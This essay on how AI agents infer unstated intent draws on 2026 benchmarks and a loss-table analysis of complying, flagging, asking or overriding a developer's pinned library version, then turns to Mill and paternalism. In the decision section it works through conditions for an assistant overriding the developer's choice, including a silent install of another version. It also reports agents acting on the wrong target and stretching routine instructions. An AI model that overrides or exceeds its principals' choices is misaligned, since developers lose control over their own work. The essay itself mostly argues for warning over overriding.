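Coding agents often have to find out what an instruction leaves out. In one example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The user seems to assume that the first payment failed, but the logs show that the customer has usually paid already and only the confirmation got lost. An agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge those customers twice.

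Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 64 software and research tasks of this kind for *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. Each task has five requirements, and the user knows only some of them or is mistaken about the cause. The agent can discover the rest from the code, records or experiments. Eight leading models had completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a full specification. The models still fell short after four attempts with feedback on what had gone wrong.

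The drop looks especially large because a task counts as a success only if the agent meets all five requirements. If the requirements were independent and an agent's success rate on each fell from 95% to 75%, its success rate on whole tasks would fall from 77% to 24%. The instructions were also unusually incomplete, since 39% of them covered none of the five requirements and none covered more than two. In 100 real coding sessions the researchers examined, 56% of first instructions left out something necessary. About half of the useful requirements users added later could have come from the project.

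Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than follow it literally, raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 percentage points. Most of the remaining failures came from poor use of evidence. Agents fixed the reported case without finding the rule behind it, never opened the record that would have settled the matter, or ignored the output of their own tests.

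Asking the user would not have solved the payment problem, because the user didn't know that customers had already paid. Asking works better when the user has the missing information. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 projects based on freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The agent first questioned a simulated client who knew all the requirements, then built the software without further help.

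GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing every test on 67 of the 100 projects. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, it scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted. So even an agent that can question a well-informed client, and mostly understands the answers, fails at least one test on about a third of projects. A real client may also have false beliefs, unlike this simulated one.

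Agents sometimes guess when they should ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software. Versions of a task differ in how clear the user's aim or the target of the action is, while the safe action stays the same. When the target was ambiguous, agents often acted on the wrong one. Cues about how much damage an action could do affected their behavior only weakly.

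This is the reverse of what GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5 Sonnet did with the apartments and meetings. The comparison is loose because the tests used different agents and tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that the apartment and meeting problems made it clear that information was missing. In a live system, an agent that doesn't notice a second database with a similar name has no reason to ask which one the user means. Agents have also taken routine instructions as permission to do more than the user meant, as ABC News reported in October 2026.

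### Comparing behaviour with a stated intention

An assistant's task is easier if the user states their intention in advance. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant that helps people stay on task at a computer. The user types an intention, such as "study", and the assistant asks up to two questions to make it more specific. Every two seconds, a language model compares the intention with what is on the screen and gives a score from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match). If the user seems distracted, the assistant shows a gentle reminder.

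Someone with YouTube on their screen may be following a lecture or avoiding work. One person in the researchers' early interviews had to switch off a website blocker to study English on YouTube, and then got distracted. When the assistant misjudges what a user is doing, the user can say so, and the language model uses the correction in later judgements. Users can therefore explain a hidden reason once instead of repeatedly dismissing the same reminder.

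On recorded sessions, the assistant's judgements were right 88% of the time. The researchers created the distracted examples by pairing one session with the intention from another, which may make them easier to spot than real lapses. If a user is off task 10% of the time and the assistant is 88% accurate whether the user is on or off task, only about 45% of its reminders would be correct.

In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants were off task about 10% of the time with this assistant and 17% with a simple reminder of their intention. Those estimates also came from a language model, so they could contain the same errors as the assistant's judgements. Participants rated their activity as matching their intentions slightly better with the assistant (4.44) than with the reminder (4.23). Some complained about wrong judgements and the number of notifications.

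### What an interruption means

Users also correct an assistant by interrupting it, and the assistant then has to work out why. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks. Half were set tasks, and the participants chose the rest.

People interrupted for three main reasons. Often the agent had made an error or got stuck in a loop. Sometimes its actions didn't match what the person wanted, which they might not have mentioned. One participant asked the agent to buy toothpaste and named the brand only after seeing what it was doing. People also took over when a page was too complicated for the agent, or to prevent an error they had seen before. An agent that took every interruption as a sign it had misunderstood the goal would often be wrong.

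Some users also rarely interrupted, while others interrupted often, made brief corrections and handed control back, or took over late and finished the task themselves. Because of these different habits, an interruption is stronger evidence of a problem from some users than from others. Suppose one user interrupts 90% of the time when something is wrong and 30% of the time when nothing is. An interruption from this user multiplies the odds of a problem by three. If another user interrupts 50% of the time when something is wrong and 1% of the time when nothing is, an interruption from that user multiplies the odds by 50.

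An agent can also learn from users' habits how they like to work. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users who had preferences, such as how often an agent should ask for confirmation, but revealed them only through the way they talked. Four models received ratings 4% to 12% higher when they took these preferences into account. Language models played the users and gave the ratings, so the gains could differ with real people.

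Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would interrupt, which improved their measures of prediction by 61% to 63% over untrained versions. Participants rated a web agent with these predictions 37% more useful than one without them. The training data left out users who rarely interrupted, although an interruption from one of them is probably the strongest evidence that something has gone wrong.

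## Comply, flag, ask or override: a worked decision

When the developer pins version 2.3.1 despite the bug fix in 2.3.4, the assistant can comply without comment, comply and flag the newer version, ask first, or override the developer and install 2.3.4. The best option depends on p, the probability that the developer chose 2.3.1 deliberately, as a signal or for a hidden reason, and on how much harm each wrong response would do.

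The losses below are illustrative, and the unit is the trouble of answering one question.

| | Loss if the pin is a mistake | Loss if it is deliberate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − p) |
| Comply and flag | 3 | 0.5 | 3 − 2.5p |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Override | 0 | 20 | 20p |

If the pin is a mistake, a note lowers the loss only from 10 to 3, because the developer may read it late or miss it. Overriding a deliberate choice causes the largest loss, since it can break the build without the developer knowing why.

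Each average loss is a straight line in p, so the best option changes where neighbouring lines cross:

```
override / ask:             20p = 1                  p = 0.05
ask / comply and flag:      1 = 3 − 2.5p             p = 0.80
comply and flag / comply:   3 − 2.5p = 10(1 − p)     p = 0.93
```

The assistant should override the user's choice if the probability that it was deliberate is below 0.05, ask if the probability is between 0.05 and 0.8, comply and flag the choice if it is between 0.8 and about 0.93, and simply comply above that. As odds of deliberate to mistaken, the thresholds are 1 to 19, 4 to 1 and 14 to 1.

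Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies the same kind of calculation to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut compared that probability with two thresholds to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. When it couldn't identify the day, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. An assistant that complies but flags a concern makes a similar compromise, doing the part it is fairly sure about and leaving the developer to decide on the rest.

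### From even odds to a decision

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the choice is deliberate, at which it should ask. It then sees that the developer typed an exact version number. If that is 12 times as likely when the choice is deliberate as when it isn't, the odds become 12 to 1 and p is 0.92, so the assistant should comply and flag. If the developer also dismissed an earlier warning about this version, and that is 3 times as likely from someone with a reason, the odds become 36 to 1 and p is 0.97, so the assistant should comply without a note.

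| Average loss | p = 0.50 | p = 0.92 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 5.00 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Comply and flag | 1.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Ask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Override | 10.00 | 18.46 | 19.46 |

At 0.92, flagging improves on silent compliance by only 0.08, so a small error in p would hardly matter. The loss from overriding would be about 27 times the loss from flagging.

The factor of 12 is less certain than the arithmetic because it is an average over different kinds of mistake. For example, a developer who copied the version number from an old tutorial would always type an exact version. If most mistakes were like that, the factor might be only 2, but the assistant should still ask.

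Multiplying the two factors is also valid only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the developer wrongly believes that 2.3.4 is an unfinished test release. That one belief would lead them both to type 2.3.1 and to dismiss the warning, so the dismissal would add little evidence. The same is true for a user who dismisses nearly every warning. If they dismiss 95% of warnings when they have a reason and 90% when they don't, a dismissal raises the odds only from 12 to about 12.7, and the assistant should still flag.

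### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general rule for when to ask:

```
value of a question  =  expected result of acting after the answer
                        −  expected result of acting now

ask if the value is greater than the cost to the user
```

At even odds, the best option without asking is to comply and flag, with an average loss of 1.75. An answer that settled the matter would remove that loss, and asking adds a loss of only 1, so the assistant should ask. At a probability of 0.92, the same answer would remove an average loss of only 0.69, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

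This assumes that the answer reveals the mistake. "Did you mean 2.3.1?" would catch a typo, but a developer who thinks 2.3.1 is the newest release will say yes. If asking caught only half of all mistakes, its average loss would be 1 + 5(1 − p). That is twice the loss from complying with a flag for any p, so the question would never be worth asking. The assistant can avoid this problem by mentioning 2.3.4 in the question.

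A question can also give the assistant a lot of information that doesn't affect the decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their assistant, which chose questions by their value, with versions that tried to reduce uncertainty about what the user meant. With one model, those versions gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test of whether agents ask for the facts that matter. The agent must make a plan when another participant has some of the facts, and a solver calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan.

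### How many questions are enough?

An assistant that works with the same person for a long time will meet many ambiguous requests. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove a bound on how many questions it needs for each one. They assume that people answer truthfully and that every question is balanced: with m possible answers, any answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was. After k questions,

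```
P(wrong action)  ≤  1 / m^k
```

If an assistant handles T requests and each question it asks has m possible answers, asking about log_m T questions per ambiguous request keeps the expected number of errors on those requests below a fixed limit. With 1,000 requests and four possible answers per question, the assistant would ask five questions about each ambiguous request, lowering the chance of error on it to at most 1 in 1,024.

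Five questions are enough, but asking all five may not be worthwhile. Suppose the chance of error falls as slowly as the bound allows, from 100% to 25%, 6.3% and 1.6% after the first three questions. If an error does 10 units of harm and a question does 1, the first question prevents 7.5 units of expected harm and the second prevents 1.9. The third prevents only 0.5, less than the harm of asking it, so the assistant should stop after two.

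Asking questions also doesn't help when the assistant doesn't notice that a person's preferences have changed. Liang and colleagues prove that without feedback after it acts, an assistant's errors can grow in proportion to the number of requests. If it updates its memory after the first error, each change of preference causes at most one error on requests that seem clear.

The test used 40 simulated users of a household robot and allowed one question per task. A robot that learned only by asking beforehand got 54% of test tasks right at first. After the users' preferences changed, it got 36% right, compared with 45% for a robot with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and had stopped asking. A robot that also learned from corrections got about 70% right both times. In a shopping task, the robot that only asked beforehand improved after the change but still did worse than the one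 that also learned from corrections.

The dismissed warning can go out of date in the same way. If the developer dismissed it because 2.3.4 broke a test and has since removed that test, the assistant's 0.97 is too high.

### Irreversible actions and busy users

Suppose that installing 2.3.1 would convert a live database to an older format and permanently delete some records. The loss from complying with a mistake is now 200, and complying with a flag is never the best option, because a note afterwards can't bring the records back. The assistant should ask whenever 200(1 − p) is more than 1, which is when p is below 0.995. Even at 0.97, the expected loss from complying would be 6. If the upgrade were the irreversible step instead, and overriding a deliberate choice meant a loss of 200, the assistant should override only when p is below 0.005.

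Now suppose the action is reversible, but the developer has already had many interruptions today. The loss from a question is 2, and the loss from a note is 0.5 higher than before, whether or not the pin is a mistake. The thresholds become 0.10, 0.60 and 0.87. At 0.92, the developer now gets version 2.3.1 without a note. However, the range in which the assistant overrides has doubled, so it would more often overrule a user who dislikes questions.

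Dong and colleagues show why a fixed confidence level can't handle such changes. They used a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. As they raised the penalty for each question, the best fixed rule went from asking until 90% confident to never asking. Across all their tests, calculating the value of each question did at least as well as the best fixed rule in 18 of 20 conditions. The two exceptions were the highest penalties in the guessing game. At the highest, it scored −0.96 points, while never asking would have scored 0. An assistant's estimates may therefore be least reliable for the users who most dislike questions.

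How much an interruption disrupts a user also varies, so a single value per user is too simple. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the effect of an interruption on a task depends on when it comes. Horvitz found that people reading longer emails wanted more time before LookOut offered to help. LookOut also let users set its losses or thresholds themselves, which seems right, since they have to deal with both the questions and the errors.

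### The unsafe bridge

The calculation still leaves out who has the right to decide. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If others know it is unsafe and have no time to warn him, they may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. But if harm is possible and not certain, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Others should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

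An assistant can nearly always warn a developer who is at the keyboard, so on Mill's view it shouldn't override the pin even when p is below 0.05. With the original losses, asking instead of overriding adds at most 1 to the average loss, which is the loss from asking one question.

Mill's rescuer also just stops the man, and doesn't carry him across a different bridge. If the developer is away and complying would do serious harm, the closest equivalent is to install nothing until they return. The assistant should obey an order to shut down, though, even if the order looks like a mistake.

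Mill supports warnings but not every obstacle to a purchase. A law may require a label on poison, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. But requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. By the same reasoning, an assistant may add a note about version 2.3.4 but shouldn't make the developer justify every choice of an old version. Dong and colleagues likewise think users should be able to decline questions.

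This argument applies to risks people take with their own interests. An outdated library can also expose a company's customers, as in the Equifax breach, so the developer may not be the only person entitled to decide. That is a reason for the company to set rules about versions and for the assistant to follow them, but it doesn't give the assistant authority of its own.

### Correcting a belief or overruling a preference

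The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses Mill's bridge to explain two views about interfering with people for their own good. Suppose a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go on if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines the soft view as allowing interference only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary.

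The encyclopedia makes a related distinction between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. If someone is about to jump out of a window thinking he will float to the ground, we may restrain him because he is wrong about the facts. If he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, restraining him means overruling his values.

The loss table reflects soft paternalism, because it sets the loss from complying with a deliberate choice at 0. If the developer knows about the bug and still wants 2.3.1, the assistant's opinion that this is unwise adds nothing to the loss. A hard paternalist would set that loss above 0.

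The hard paternalist can object that knowing the facts doesn't always protect people from choices they will regret. Alice, who stopped for doughnuts on her way to the café, knew what doughnuts were like. One reply is that people can agree to restrictions in advance, as they might accept a seat-belt law because they know they give too little weight to the future. A developer could likewise tell the assistant never to let them install a version with a known vulnerability, and enforcing that rule later would respect the developer's decision. Without such an agreement, the assistant has to rely on its own idea of what is good for the user, and it may be wrong about what they value.

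Soft paternalism also has a problem, because beliefs and values are hard to tell apart from outside. A developer who calls 2.3.4 "too risky" may overestimate the chance of a broken build, or may mind a broken build more than the assistant expects. An assistant eager to intervene could treat any disagreement as a false belief. The safest test is to tell the developer the relevant fact and accept their choice if they stick with it.

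Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a similar limit for AI systems that influence what people want. They call it epistemic integrity, and it covers every belief that shapes a person's preferences:

```
expected error in the belief after a step  ≤  error before it
```

The system must at least not make such errors worse, and it may help correct them where there is reliable evidence. Kanwal and Tran apply this only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement. They cite their own earlier research, in which students' preferences about education depended partly on inaccurate beliefs and changed when those beliefs were corrected.

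Under this rule, an assistant could pin 2.3.1 without comment, since that wouldn't make the developer's beliefs less accurate. A note about 2.3.4 would make them more accurate. Secretly installing 2.3.4 would break the rule if the developer's later preferences depended on believing that the project used 2.3.1. But an announced override could satisfy the rule, so it doesn't replace Mill's condition that there must be no time for a warning.

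Kanwal and Tran advise caution because it can be unclear whether someone has made a factual error. The release notes for 2.3.4, for example, may not mention a new fault that the developer has already found. Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences away from what they would otherwise have become, but concede that this works poorly for addiction, where preserving the person's agency may require intervening. They leave open which preference changes should count as improvements.
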